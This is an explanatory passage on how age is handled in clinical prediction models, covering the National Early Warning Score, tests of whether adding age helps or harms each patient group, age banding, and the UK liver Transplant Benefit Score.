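A model trained on matched groups also cannot learn that the disease becomes more common with age, so its predicted risks need correcting before use. Suppose it was trained on equal numbers of patients and healthy people and gives a 65-year-old a risk of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If 1% of people that age have the disease, multiplying the odds by 0.01/0.99 gives a risk of about 4%. The correction puts age back into the prediction, using the disease's base rate in the population instead of its rate among study participants.

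### Adjusting for age

Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried inverse probability weighting, an adjustment that keeps everyone in the data. It estimates each person's chance of being a patient from age and sex, then gives patients a weight of 1 divided by that chance and healthy people a weight of 1 divided by their chance of being healthy. If the estimates are right, the weighted groups have the same mix of ages. The method reduced the models' use of age and sex but did not remove it, probably because the logistic regression that estimated the chances did not fit how they really varied with age and sex.

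The weights can also become extreme. With the mPower ages and the bell-curve assumption, a 30-year-old would have a 0.7% chance of being a patient. A patient of that age would get a weight of about 140, and a healthy person of the same age a weight of about 1. A few unusual young patients could then dominate the model, as the 50 older patients did in the earlier example of reweighting. Reweighting could not have fixed the COVID-19 data, because it included no small children with COVID-19.

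Another method is to predict each measurement from age and train the model on the difference between the measured and predicted values. For walking data, the model would train on how much slower or faster each person walks than is usual at that age. But if the developers estimate the usual speed from patients and healthy people together, they may also remove part of the disease's effect, because most of the older people in data like mPower's are patients.

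### Testing against an age-only model

A developer can build an age-only model without new patients by training it on the same people as the main model, with age (and usually sex) as its only inputs, and testing both on the same held-out people. In Schwab's results, the phone tests alone did not beat age and sex, but adding them to age and sex improved prediction. The second comparison is the better way to judge whether the phone tests are useful.

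Developers who leave age out of the main model still need the age-only model, because the main model may be estimating age. An AUROC of 0.81 from walking data is less impressive when age alone would reach about 0.93 in the same study.

Running the comparison within narrow age bands is a stricter check, because age varies little within each band and an age-only model can't use it to predict much. In mPower, the leading models failed this check for people aged 75 and over. But each band needs enough people for a reliable comparison, and that oldest group was the smallest.

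Beating an age-only model doesn't rule out other shortcuts. The COVID-19 networks that relied on markers or on a hospital's way of preparing images would have beaten an age-only model if their patients and comparison groups had been the same age. Roberts and colleagues recommend also running COVID-19 models on X-rays from before the pandemic, where every positive result must be wrong. Those X-rays would need to include adults to expose a model that has learned to detect adults.

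## The National Early Warning Score, which leaves age out

The COVID-19 and Parkinson's models picked up age from their other inputs. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals across the UK use to spot adults whose condition is getting worse, is much less able to do so. It uses a handful of vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, which differ only slightly between younger and older patients. Its designers considered including age and decided against it.

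### How the score works

The Royal College of Physicians introduced the score in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (2012) and revised it in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). A nurse takes six measurements, notes whether the patient needs extra oxygen, and adds up the points. These are the 2017 points, though some patients with chronic lung disease have a separate oxygen scale.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
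|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Breathing | air | – | extra oxygen | – |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | alert | – | – | newly confused, drowsy or unresponsive |
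| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A patient with a breathing rate of 22 a minute (2 points), an oxygen saturation of 95% on air (1 point) and a pulse of 96 (1 point), whose other measurements are normal, scores 4. At a score of 1 to 4, a nurse assesses the patient and repeats the measurements at least every four to six hours. If the patient's systolic pressure then falls to 108, the score rises to 5, the key threshold. A doctor or specialist nurse must review the patient urgently, and staff repeat the measurements at least hourly. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and monitoring becomes continuous. A 3 for any single measurement also calls for an urgent review by a ward doctor.

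A given National Early Warning Score (NEWS) triggers the same clinical response whether the patient is 25 or 85. Age only limits who gets a score. The Royal College of Physicians advises against using NEWS for children under 16, whose bodies can respond differently to acute illness.

### Why the College left age out

The 2012 report covers age in one paragraph. It accepts that older patients are at higher risk, but says that the relationship between age and the body's response to illness is complex and that age in years is not always a good guide to biological age. The working party was "unconvinced" that the score needed an "arbitrary weighting" for age. The 2017 report's paragraph on age is almost identical. The College scheduled its next formal review for 2022, but researchers were still testing the 2017 version of the score in 2026.

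Both paragraphs cite a single study, which favours including age. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2008), in *Should age be included as a component of track and trigger systems*, examined 9,987 sets of vital signs from hospital admissions, 8.4% of which ended in death. Among patients who met the same alarm criterion, death rates rose with age. They concluded that including age "could be advantageous". Gary Smith, the lead author, was a member of the 2012 working party, so the group presumably knew the result well.

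The College had other reasons to keep the score short. Nurses often add it up by hand at the bedside, and the 2012 report warned that including characteristics such as age and sex could make a score "extremely complex and cumbersome". Hospitals had also been using many different warning scores, often with local changes, so staff who moved had to learn a new one. The College therefore doesn't let hospitals change the points and still call the score NEWS. The need for a common score is a good argument against each hospital adding its own age points, but not against adding the same ones everywhere.

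A better argument for leaving age out is that it doesn't change during a hospital stay. Points for age would raise all of a patient's scores by the same amount, so they wouldn't help staff see whether the patient was getting worse, which is a large part of what the score is for.

*One Score Fits All?*, a 2026 review of warning scores for older emergency patients, instead attributes the omission to age improving the AUROC only slightly, and criticizes that comparison for ignoring calibration and dividing age only at 65. The College's paragraphs on age do not mention the AUROC, but the criticism about calibration is important because leaving age out harms calibration most.

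### Risk of death by age band

Nissen, Candel and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Age on Predictive Performance of National Early Warning Score*, tested NEWS on 14,809 adults arriving at emergency departments in Denmark and 50,448 in the Netherlands. About 2.5% of the Danish patients and 2.8% of the Dutch patients died in hospital.

NEWS gives points instead of probabilities, so the team fitted a logistic regression to the Danish data to convert points into a risk of death. They fitted a second regression that added age as a smooth curve, then applied both unchanged to the Dutch patients.

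They measured calibration in each age band with the calibration intercept, which is the gap between actual and predicted risk in log-odds and is ideally zero. Raising e to the power of the intercept gives the actual odds of death divided by the predicted odds. For Danish patients aged 18 to 64, the intercept of the model without age was −1.26, so their actual odds were about a quarter of the predicted odds (e^(−1.26) ≈ 0.28). For those over 80 it was +0.75, so the actual odds were about double (e^0.75 ≈ 2.1). If the score alone implies a 3% risk, the real risk is therefore about 0.9% for a typical patient under 65 and 6% for one over 80.

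| Patients | Actual ÷ predicted odds, without age | With age | AUROC, without age | With age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 18–64 | 0.28 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Denmark, 65–80 | 1.27 | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Denmark, over 80 | 2.12 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Denmark, all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Netherlands, 18–64 | 0.41 | 1.43 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Netherlands, 65–80 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
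| Netherlands, over 80 | 1.99 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Netherlands, all | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Like other models without age, the formula averages risk over all ages, and the vital signs do little to make up for the missing information. In the Danish data, the median NEWS was 1 in the youngest age band and 2 in the oldest, but the death rates were 0.6% and 6.5%. *A Real‐Time Prospective Evaluation of the Prognostic Accuracy of SIRS, MEWS, NEWS2* (2026) also reports that older emergency patients died more often than younger ones, although the two groups' scores were distributed in much the same way.

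Adding age to the formula stopped it from understating the risk of death for patients above 80 in Denmark, and slightly overcorrected in the Netherlands. The result for younger Dutch patients is less clear. Nissen and colleagues conclude from the calibration slope that the formula with age still overstated their risk, but the intercept of +0.36 means that more of them died than it predicted.

### Overall and within-band discrimination

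Adding age raised the overall AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 in Denmark and from 0.75 to 0.82 in the Netherlands, but it raised the AUROC within each of the two older age bands by at most 0.01. The overall AUROC can rise more because it compares every patient who died with every patient who survived, and in most of those pairs the two patients come from different age bands.

In the Danish data, 46 patients aged 18 to 64 died, along with 156 aged 65 to 80 and 163 over 80. These counts and the size of each band show how often a patient who died was older than a survivor. Across all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died was in an older band in 61%, the same band in 26%, and a younger band in 13%. A model using only these three age bands would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.74 (0.61 plus half of 0.26, because patients in the same band would get the same score).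 NEWS, which uses vital signs but not age, reached 0.82.

Suppose an 85-year-old who died and a 30-year-old who survived both scored 4 on arrival. They tie without age, but a model that includes age correctly ranks the 85-year-old as being at higher risk. Two 85-year-olds who both scored 4 are still tied. Combining the AUROC for each age band with the shares above suggests that about nine-tenths of the Danish improvement came from pairs of patients in different bands.

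Most of the remainder came from the 18–64 band, where the AUROC rose by 0.05. That band spans 47 years, so age can still separate a 25-year-old from a 60-year-old. The Danish figure is uncertain because so few of these patients died, but the AUROC also rose in the Dutch data, by 0.03.

Adding age to the score improves its predictions overall, because older patients die more often, and it helps a doctor estimate one patient's risk. But it barely helps a nurse decide which of two 85-year-olds to see first.

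### What admission to intensive care measures

Age did not help predict which patients would go to intensive care (P = 0.58), although it was the strongest predictor of death. In Denmark, 2.5% of patients aged 18 to 64 went to intensive care, as did 3.3% of those aged 65 to 80 and 3.0% of those over 80.

When doctors decide whether to admit a patient to intensive care, they consider how ill the patient is, whether the patient is likely to benefit and wants such treatment, and whether a bed is free. The younger Danish patients had about four admissions for every death in hospital, while those over 80 had about one for every two deaths. If doctors admit fewer very old patients than younger patients who are equally ill, that offsets the higher risk that comes with age, and age appears not to matter. Nissen and colleagues say they cannot rule out ageism.

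A model trained to predict admission would learn these decisions and could give the oldest patients a reassuringly low score. Deaths in hospital are also an imperfect measure of illness, because a decision to limit treatment can make death more likely. The results for death were similar in Denmark and the Netherlands, which Nissen and colleagues take as a sign that such decisions had a limited effect on those results.

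### Changing the thresholds instead of adding points

Using different normal ranges for vital signs at each age can improve the ranking of patients who are the same age, which adding a fixed number of points for age can't do. For example, the score gives 1 point for a systolic blood pressure of 105 at any age. Many healthy 20-year-olds have a pressure that low, but it would be a large fall for an 80-year-old whose usual reading is 150.

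Shamout, Zhu and colleagues (2019) built a score on this principle in *Early warning score adjusted for age to predict the composite outcome*. They were concerned that earlier scores suited older people best. The patients used to develop ViEWS, which the College adapted to make NEWS, had a median age of 67.7.

The team used 2.5 million sets of vital signs from 142,806 admissions to four Oxford hospitals. They set the thresholds for each age using patients within five years of it, so the thresholds for age 30 came from patients aged 25 to 35. They searched the distribution of each vital sign for the cut-offs that best predicted death, cardiac arrest or unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours. They then tested the score on later emergency admissions in Oxford and on 233,632 in Portsmouth.

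| Ages and place | AUROC, NEWS | AUROC, age-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| 16–45, Oxford | 0.763 | 0.820 |
| 16–45, Portsmouth | 0.836 | 0.840 |
| 46 and over, Oxford | 0.836 | 0.839 |
| 46 and over, Portsmouth | 0.830 | 0.825 |

The clearest benefit of the age-specific score was fewer alerts for younger patients. With cut-offs that caught 80% of the measurements taken in the 24 hours before one of these events, NEWS flagged 52.4% of all measurements from younger patients in Oxford, while the age-specific score flagged 28.6%. In Portsmouth the gap was much smaller, at 30.4% and 26.5%. Alert rates for older patients were about the same with either score.

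The Oxford result may overstate the new score's performance, because the team developed the score on earlier patients from the same hospitals. The data behind ViEWS came from Portsmouth. Among older patients, each score did slightly better in the city its data came from. The young groups also had few events. Only 47 of the Oxford test admissions among people aged 16 to 39 included one, and the team treated repeated measurements from the same patient as independent, so the confidence interval for ages 16 to 45 (0.815 to 0.824) is too narrow.

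Nurses could not easily use different thresholds for every year of age on a paper chart. Shamout and colleagues suggest their method for computer-calculated scores. Many hospitals now have systems that calculate scores, but the College's 2017 report requires electronic versions to keep the standard points and triggers.

### Tests in the oldest patients

Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, compared five scores in 50,645 patients at a hospital in Rome, 2.4% of whom died or went to intensive care within 24 hours. NEWS had the highest AUROC, at 0.782, while the International Early Warning Score, which adds age and sex to the NEWS measurements, reached 0.779. This fits the Danish and Dutch results for patients over 80. The AUROC of both scores fell with age, most steeply after 90.

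NEWS alerts were also unreliable. At the cut-off where roughly one in ten flagged patients was expected to deteriorate, the score caught 41.5% of the patients who deteriorated, and about 90% of its alerts were false.

Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, tried new thresholds for frail older people. Their score gives points for a temperature above 37.1 °C or a pulse above 75, which NEWS can treat as normal, but allows faster breathing and lower oxygen saturation than NEWS does. It also counts pain, agitation and how much oxygen the patient needs. Among 511 patients on Belgian geriatric wards, with a median age of 85, its AUROC was 0.796, against 0.732 for NEWS. At a threshold of 5 points, 50% of its alerts were correct, compared with 37% for NEWS.

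That result is promising but less conclusive than it looks, because only 31 of the 348 events were deaths, transfers to intensive care or unexpected moves to palliative care. The rest were urgent treatments, such as antibiotics or oxygen, which doctors had probably ordered partly because of the vital signs the score uses. A score can predict such decisions well without predicting which patients are in most danger.

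### Would adding age cause too many alerts?

The main practical objection to adding age is that staff would receive many more alerts for older patients, or that younger patients would receive fewer. The size of the shift depends on how many NEWS points a year of age is worth. *Discrimination of the National Early Warning Score*, a 2026 study of heart and circulatory emergencies at one hospital, gives a rough idea. In a model with both, each point multiplied the odds of death by 1.286 and each year of age by 1.047. One point is therefore worth

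ln(1.286) / ln(1.047) = 5.5 years

A 40-year difference in age affects the risk of death about as much as 7 points on the score. By this measure, a 75-year-old with entirely normal vital signs has about the same risk as a 35-year-old who scores 7, the level that calls for an emergency team. But the team may be able to help the 35-year-old immediately, while the 75-year-old may have nothing to treat. If a hospital sent its staff to the patients with the highest predicted risk of death, it could neglect seriously ill young people. The number of points would differ in other patients, but the problem would remain wherever age strongly affects risk.

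The College's working party judged NEWS mainly by deaths within 24 hours, while Nissen and colleagues counted deaths at any point in the hospital stay. An 85-year-old who dies two weeks after arriving may not have needed an urgent review on the first day. Their study shows that NEWS understates the risk of death in hospital in patients over 80, but not how far it understates their risk in the next 24 hours.

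Nissen and colleagues expect that adding age would not raise the average workload, because at any reasonable risk threshold their formula would find more of the patients who die and wrongly flag fewer of those who survive. On their bedside chart, a patient with the score of 4 from the earlier example has a risk below 6% at age 76 and of 6 to 8% at age 84. If the hospital urgently reviewed every patient with a risk of 6% or more, it would review the 84-year-old but not the 76-year-old, and it would also review everyone over 90 with a score above 3. The average workload could therefore stay the same while work increased on a geriatric ward and decreased elsewhere. Nissen and colleagues call for randomised trials before hospitals adopt the formula.

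Nearly all the patients in the Rome data were old. At the more sensitive of two cut-offs, the figures for each score imply that NEWS would flag about 309 of every 1,000 patients over 80, and the International Early Warning Score about 375. The 66 extra alerts would identify one or two more patients who were about to deteriorate.

The College has already rejected extra alerts on similar grounds. In 2012, a score of 3 on any single measurement had the same priority as a total score of 5. The 2017 report lowered the priority of a single 3 after an analysis found that the rule would increase workload by 40% and detect only 3% more adverse outcomes.

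Leaving age out still involves a choice between age groups. In Oxford, reaching 80% sensitivity with NEWS meant flagging more than half of the measurements from younger patients. NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England, also points out that older patients are more likely to be monitored with warning scores. The patients whose risk of death NEWS understates are therefore among those it covers most.

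A hospital could keep the standard NEWS triggers and show the doctor an age-adjusted risk of death beside the score. The doctor would then have a better estimate when discussing treatment with the patient or family. This would not reduce false alarms, though, and staff would need to understand that the score is for deciding who gets a visit and how soon, while the second number estimates the risk of death. Unlike the age-free scores in some plans for rationing ventilators, NEWS is not used to ration treatment, so a hospital can add information to it without taking treatment away from anyone.

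## Sleep apnoea and intensive-care models tested with and without age

Adding age to the National Early Warning Score improved its predictions of death overall. Average performance can improve even when predictions get worse for some patients, because the largest groups dominate the average. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, proposed a test that checks each group separately.

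### The two conditions

The developers train two models on the same patients. One, h, uses a group attribute such as age band or sex, and the other, h₀, leaves it out. R_g is a model's error rate in group g, the share of that group's patients for whom its yes-or-no prediction is wrong. Let h_g stand for the predictions h gives when the user enters group g. The model passes the test if

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g

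R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every pair of groups g and g′

The first condition means that every group gets predictions at least as accurate as those from the model without the attribute. The second means that no group would get more accurate predictions by reporting another group's attribute. If women over 60 would get fewer wrong diagnoses by giving their age as 45, the model fails the second condition.

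Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that people who disclose personal information should get something in return, and that a model that fails the test gives some of them a reason to lie or withhold it. Hospital patients can rarely hide their age, but a model that adjusts for age in the wrong way still fails the second condition. Developers can replace the error rate with another measure, such as the AUROC or calibration.

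### The sleep apnoea model

In obstructive sleep apnoea, the throat repeatedly closes during sleep and interrupts breathing. The team trained logistic regressions, with and without terms for sex and three age bands, to detect it in 1,152 patients. The table gives error rates on the training patients, and its last column converts the difference into approximate numbers of patients.

| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex | Change in wrong predictions |
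|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 5 fewer |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | 1 more |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 4 fewer |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 1 fewer |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | 3 more |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 5 fewer |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 11 fewer |

The model fails the first condition for men under 30 and women over 60, but the evidence of harm is weak. Only patients for whom the two models disagree can show which is better. If the models disagreed about just three women over 60, and the model with age was wrong each time, that would happen by chance one time in eight.

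On patients held back from training, the model with age and sex was wrong 34.2% of the time, 1 percentage point more than the model without them. No group benefited from including age and sex, and the large benefit for young women had disappeared. The team had evened out the share of sick patients across groups for this experiment, which may explain part of the rise in error. The test set was a fifth of the data, so it probably included only about ten patients from each of the two youngest groups, and one wrong prediction would change such a group's error rate by about 10 percentage points.

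### Why adding age can make predictions worse

Adding age can't make an ideal model worse. If a model gave the exact probability of disease for each combination of age and measurements, flagging every patient above 50% would cause no more errors in any age band than a rule that ignored age. When adding age does make a model worse, the cause is how the model represents age, how the developers chose the model, or having too few patients.

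Most models add a fixed amount to the risk score for each attribute. Suriyakumar and colleagues show how this can fail with an invented example of 101 people:

| Group | Sick | Healthy | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

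Without age and sex, the best model predicts that everyone is healthy. A model that uses them can give older men a negative score, which means healthy, and add enough points for being young to flag the young men and enough for being female to flag the older women. Young women get both additions, so the model wrongly flags all 24 of them. They would do better under the model without age and sex, or by reporting that they were older men, so the model that uses age and sex fails both conditions. A separate term for being both young and female would remove all the errors.

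An age term that only adds a fixed amount to the prediction can't change the effects of other inputs, so the model can't represent effects that shrink with age, such as that of smoking. Adding the term may then improve predictions on average while making them worse for older smokers.

Choosing a model by its average error can also favour one group. In another of the paper's examples, a model can use only one of two diagnostic tests. Without group attributes, it makes 20 errors in each of two groups, A and B. With them, it makes 20 errors in A and 5 in B using the first test, or 10 in A and 20 in B using the second. Choosing by average error selects the first test, which gives 25 errors in total against 30, so group A gains nothing, although the second test would have halved its errors. The paper counts this as a failure for A, though its figures show A no worse off than without the attributes.

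In small samples, chance alone can lead a model to the wrong prediction. The paper describes a group with 60 sick and 65 healthy people in the training data, from a population where 130 of every 250 are sick. A model with group attributes learns to call the whole group healthy rather than sick. This lowers its training errors from 65 to 60 but raises its errors in the population from 120 to 130 per 250.

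### Six datasets

The team repeated the test on six clinical datasets. Four came from intensive care, including two of patients with cardiogenic shock (a heart too weak to supply the organs), and the models for these four predicted death. The team grouped patients by age band and sex, except in the last dataset, where it used age band and HIV status.

The table compares two kinds of logistic regression against a model without group attributes. "Added terms" is the standard method, which adds a fixed term for each attribute. "Separate models" means one model per group, trained only on that group's patients. Changes are in percentage points of error on held-out patients, so negative numbers are improvements. A group counts as harmed if its error rose by a statistically significant amount.

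| Prediction | Patients | Added terms: change | Groups harmed | Separate models: change | Groups harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | +1.0 | 4 of 6 | −7.0 | 2 of 6 |
| Death, cardiogenic shock (eICU) | 1,341 | +0.4 | 2 of 4 | +0.9 | 2 of 4 |
| Death, cardiogenic shock (MIMIC) | 5,289 | −0.3 | 0 of 4 | −2.2 | 0 of 4 |
| Heart disease | 181 | +1.3 | 1 of 4 | −2.6 | 1 of 4 |
| Death in intensive care (MIMIC) | 25,366 | +0.2 | 4 of 6 | −3.2 | 1 of 6 |
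| Death in intensive care (SAPS) | 7,797 | 0.0 | 2 of 4 | −0.4 | 1 of 4 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the standard method harmed at least one group in four of the six datasets by error rate, and in five by AUROC or calibration. By the group counts above, the error-rate figure is five, not four. The researchers used a 10% significance level, at which about 3 of the 28 groups would seem harmed by chance if the added terms made no difference. The standard method harmed 13 groups, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

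The harm measured by AUROC was tiny. In five of the datasets, no group's AUROC fell by more than 0.001. As with age points in the National Early Warning Score, a fixed addition barely changes how patients rank within a group and mainly changes which patients cross the cut-off.

No method avoided harm in every case. In the eICU data, the standard method harmed older men. Replacing it with one term for each combination of age and sex fixed this but harmed older women. The best method also depended on the kind of model, and the results for neural networks are hard to interpret because some failed to train properly. On the SAPS data, the network without group attributes was wrong about 62% of the time, so almost any change would have looked like an improvement.

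### Separate models and small groups

Separate models cut the overall error in five datasets, while the added terms cut it in one. This may be because separate models let every input have a different effect in each group. In the large MIMIC dataset, separate models cut one group's error by 20.8 points and raised no group's error by more than 0.6 points.

Separate models each learn from fewer patients. The apnoea data had 26 inputs, so a separate logistic regression for the 48 women under 30 would need 27 coefficients. If those women had apnoea as often as the rest of the patients (23%), only about 11 of them were cases. In the SAPS data, separate models raised one group's error by 23.3 points. This may be because HIV-positive patients were probably a small share of that dataset.

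Suriyakumar and colleagues prove a condition under which a gain seen in training will carry over to new patients:

n_g ≥ [4D ln(2n_g/D + 1) + ln(8/δ)] / gain²

n_g is the number of training patients in the group, δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, and D measures how flexible the model is (27 for a linear model with 26 inputs). Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many patients. For the 11.3-point gain among women under 30, with δ at 5%, the condition requires more than 70,000 women in that group. The formula covers the worst possible data, so a real gain can occur in a much smaller group, but the formula does not guarantee it.

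### How many patients the test needs

Comparing two finished models on new patients takes far fewer people than this guarantee, but still more than most small age bands contain. If the models disagree about 10% of a group and adding age raises the group's error by 3 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting the harm at the 5% level requires about 680 patients from that group. The apnoea data had only 49 men under 30.

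Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, proved a limit for any test of whether every group benefits. They average two chances of error: finding a benefit when at least one group gets none, and missing a benefit that every group gets. Guessing gives 50%. With four equal groups and yes-or-no predictions, keeping the worst-case error below 25% requires at least

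ln 5 / ln(1 + ε²)

patients per group, where ε is the smallest benefit worth having. That is about 4,000 for a benefit of 2 points and 400,000 for 0.2 points. These figures assume that the models disagree about every patient. If they disagree about 10%, the same method gives a tenth as many, which is still 40,000 for the smaller benefit.

Cornelis and colleagues then predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days, with and without age band (18 to 45, or over 45) and race. Adding both cut the error by 0.6 points for white patients over 45 but raised it by 2.2 points for the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. They calculated that any test for a minimum benefit of 0.2 points could be wrong at least 40% of the time.

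When they predicted the length of stay in days instead, adding age and race reduced the squared error in all four groups. The reduction was largest for younger non-white patients, the group with the biggest loss in the yes-or-no prediction. The apparent harm may therefore have been due to chance (2.2 points is about 15 patients) or to the three-day cut-off.

Larger databases don't remove the problem if the groups are narrow. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to examine where two models disagree. The result was clear for heart patients as a whole. For a smaller group defined by both age and heart diagnosis, the estimate was high but too uncertain to act on.

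*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares an optimist, who assumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who assumes it is unfair until the data show otherwise. In very small groups, the data can rarely change either one's mind, so the starting assumption decides the matter. Cornelis and colleagues expect developers in this position to leave the attributes out of the model. That is reasonable for an HIV test or a question about sexual history, which places a burden on the patient. The argument is weaker for age, because it is already in the record and is known to affect the risk of most diseases.

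### The harm from cutting age into categories

All the methods in the six-dataset study put age into bands. For apnoea, patients aged 31 and 59 therefore get the same age adjustment, which changes abruptly at 60.

Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, measured how much this kind of banding worsens predictions. They trained models on the records of English general practices to predict hip fracture in women and heart and circulatory disease in both sexes, then tested them on Scottish patients. They scored the models with the c-index, which extends the AUROC to outcomes that happen at different times. The results below are for training samples with 2,000 fractures or cases of disease.

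| How the model used age | Hip fracture | Heart and circulatory disease |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, split at the median | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| Three equal groups | 0.843 | 0.791 |
| Ten-year bands | 0.874 | 0.805 |
| Five-year bands | 0.885 | 0.811 |
| A number, with a straight-line effect | 0.888 | 0.814 |
| A number, with a smooth curve | 0.888 | 0.813 |

Splitting age at the median lost the most predictive performance, since it treated a woman of 55 much like one of 90. Five-year bands lost very little here, but they need more data because the model estimates a separate effect for each band. With only 25 cases of heart and circulatory disease in training, the bands gave a c-index of 0.748, compared with 0.792 for modelling age as a straight line.

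Developers still often split continuous inputs into categories. Ma, Dhiman and colleagues (2023), in *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, reviewed 118 studies published in July 2020. Researchers categorised at least one continuous input in 67 of them, and gave no reason in 56 of those 67.

Developers usually split age into groups for convenience. *Development and internal validation of a preliminary nomogram for the early prediction* describes a chart for predicting lasting ankle instability after a sprain. Its developers found that a smooth curve for age fitted slightly better than a split at 23 (c-index 0.835 against 0.831), but kept the split because it was easier to use at the bedside. Collins and colleagues point out that developers can keep age as a number while building the model and convert the result to a points chart afterwards.

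### A better age term or no age term

Exact knowledge of age can't hurt an ideal model, so one reply to a failed test is to improve the age term. The developers could use age in years, let its effect follow a curve, and let it change the effects of other inputs such as smoking. A smooth curve also uses information from neighbouring ages, so patients in their early thirties help to estimate the risk at 28. Separate models succeeded in most of the six datasets, which supports this reply because it suggests that the groups differed in ways the added terms could not represent. But Suriyakumar and colleagues did not test age in years, so it is unknown how many of the 13 harmed groups a better term would have helped.

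The reply is weaker when there are too few patients. Letting age change the effects of all 26 apnoea inputs would add 26 coefficients, and the errors in estimating them could outweigh the benefit, as in the invented study of young adults. *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) proposes a compromise between added terms and separate models. The method lets effects differ between groups but restrains the differences, so that estimates for small groups can draw on data from large ones.

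Developers can also give each group whichever model predicts best for it. If the apnoea model without age and sex were used for men under 30 and women over 60, the overall training error would fall from 19.4% to about 19.1%. The clinic would still need each patient's age and sex to choose the model. Developers would also have to check the choice on new patients, because the model that predicts best in a group of 49 may do so only by chance.

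A developer who keeps age in years can still use age bands to check the results. For the first condition, the developer compares the errors in each band with and without age. For the second, the developer checks whether, for example, 65-year-olds would get better predictions if the model treated them as 55. Passing both conditions doesn't give certainty about any one patient, because they compare group averages.

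The test also assumes that each group wants the most accurate predictions. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that this assumption fails when people prefer a particular prediction. A patient who needs a scarce treatment may prefer a score that overstates their urgency to an accurate one.

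## The UK liver allocation score, which counts age

Donated livers are one such scarce treatment, and since March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, has offered many of them using a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. The formula includes age and tends to rank older patients above younger ones who are just as ill. Most of the evidence suggests that this happens more because of what the score counts than because of the ages of the patients whose data were used to build it.

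### How the score works

Before 2018, a donated liver usually went to the local transplant centre, which gave it to its sickest suitable patient. Centres measured sickness with UKELD, a formula based on a few blood tests. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of launch slides, describes the replacement. When a liver becomes available, a computer scores the suitable adults on the national list using 21 facts about each patient and 7 about the donor, and NHS Blood and Transplant offers the liver to the highest scorer.

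The score combines two survival models. One estimates S₀(t), the chance that the patient will still be alive after t years without a transplant. The other estimates S₁(t), the same chance with this particular liver. The score is the area between the two curves over five years:

score = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

Each area is the average time the patient would live during the next five years. The score is therefore the average number of days gained in that period, so it cannot exceed 1,826 however long the patient would live.

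The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes the score more simply, as the difference between a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. This can give a different result from the area between the survival curves. Without a transplant, a patient who would die in two months and one who would die in four years both have no chance of reaching five years, but measured by the area, the first patient gains almost four more years of benefit than the second.

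Both models use the patient's age, and the second also uses the donor's. Older age shortens predicted survival without a transplant, which raises the score. It could also shorten survival after a transplant, which would lower the score, but most patients of any age survive at least five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025* puts five-year survival at 83% for adults having a planned first transplant.

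The developers fitted separate models for patients with and without liver cancer. The table shows how many patients each model learned from.

| Model | Without liver cancer (2006–2012) | With liver cancer (2009–2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3,859 | 660 |
| Survival after a transplant | 2,495 | 430 |

The slides do not give these patients' ages. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports a median age of 55 for adults joining the list for a planned transplant in 2017/18, and medians of 54 to 56 in the years since, so the training patients were probably of similar ages. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022. It used data from operations between 2006 and 2016 for the model of survival after transplant.

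The score covers only livers from donors who died of brain injury, about half of the total. Transplant centres choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts stopped. Children and people with sudden liver failure are on separate, higher-priority lists.

### How a five-year limit reverses the order

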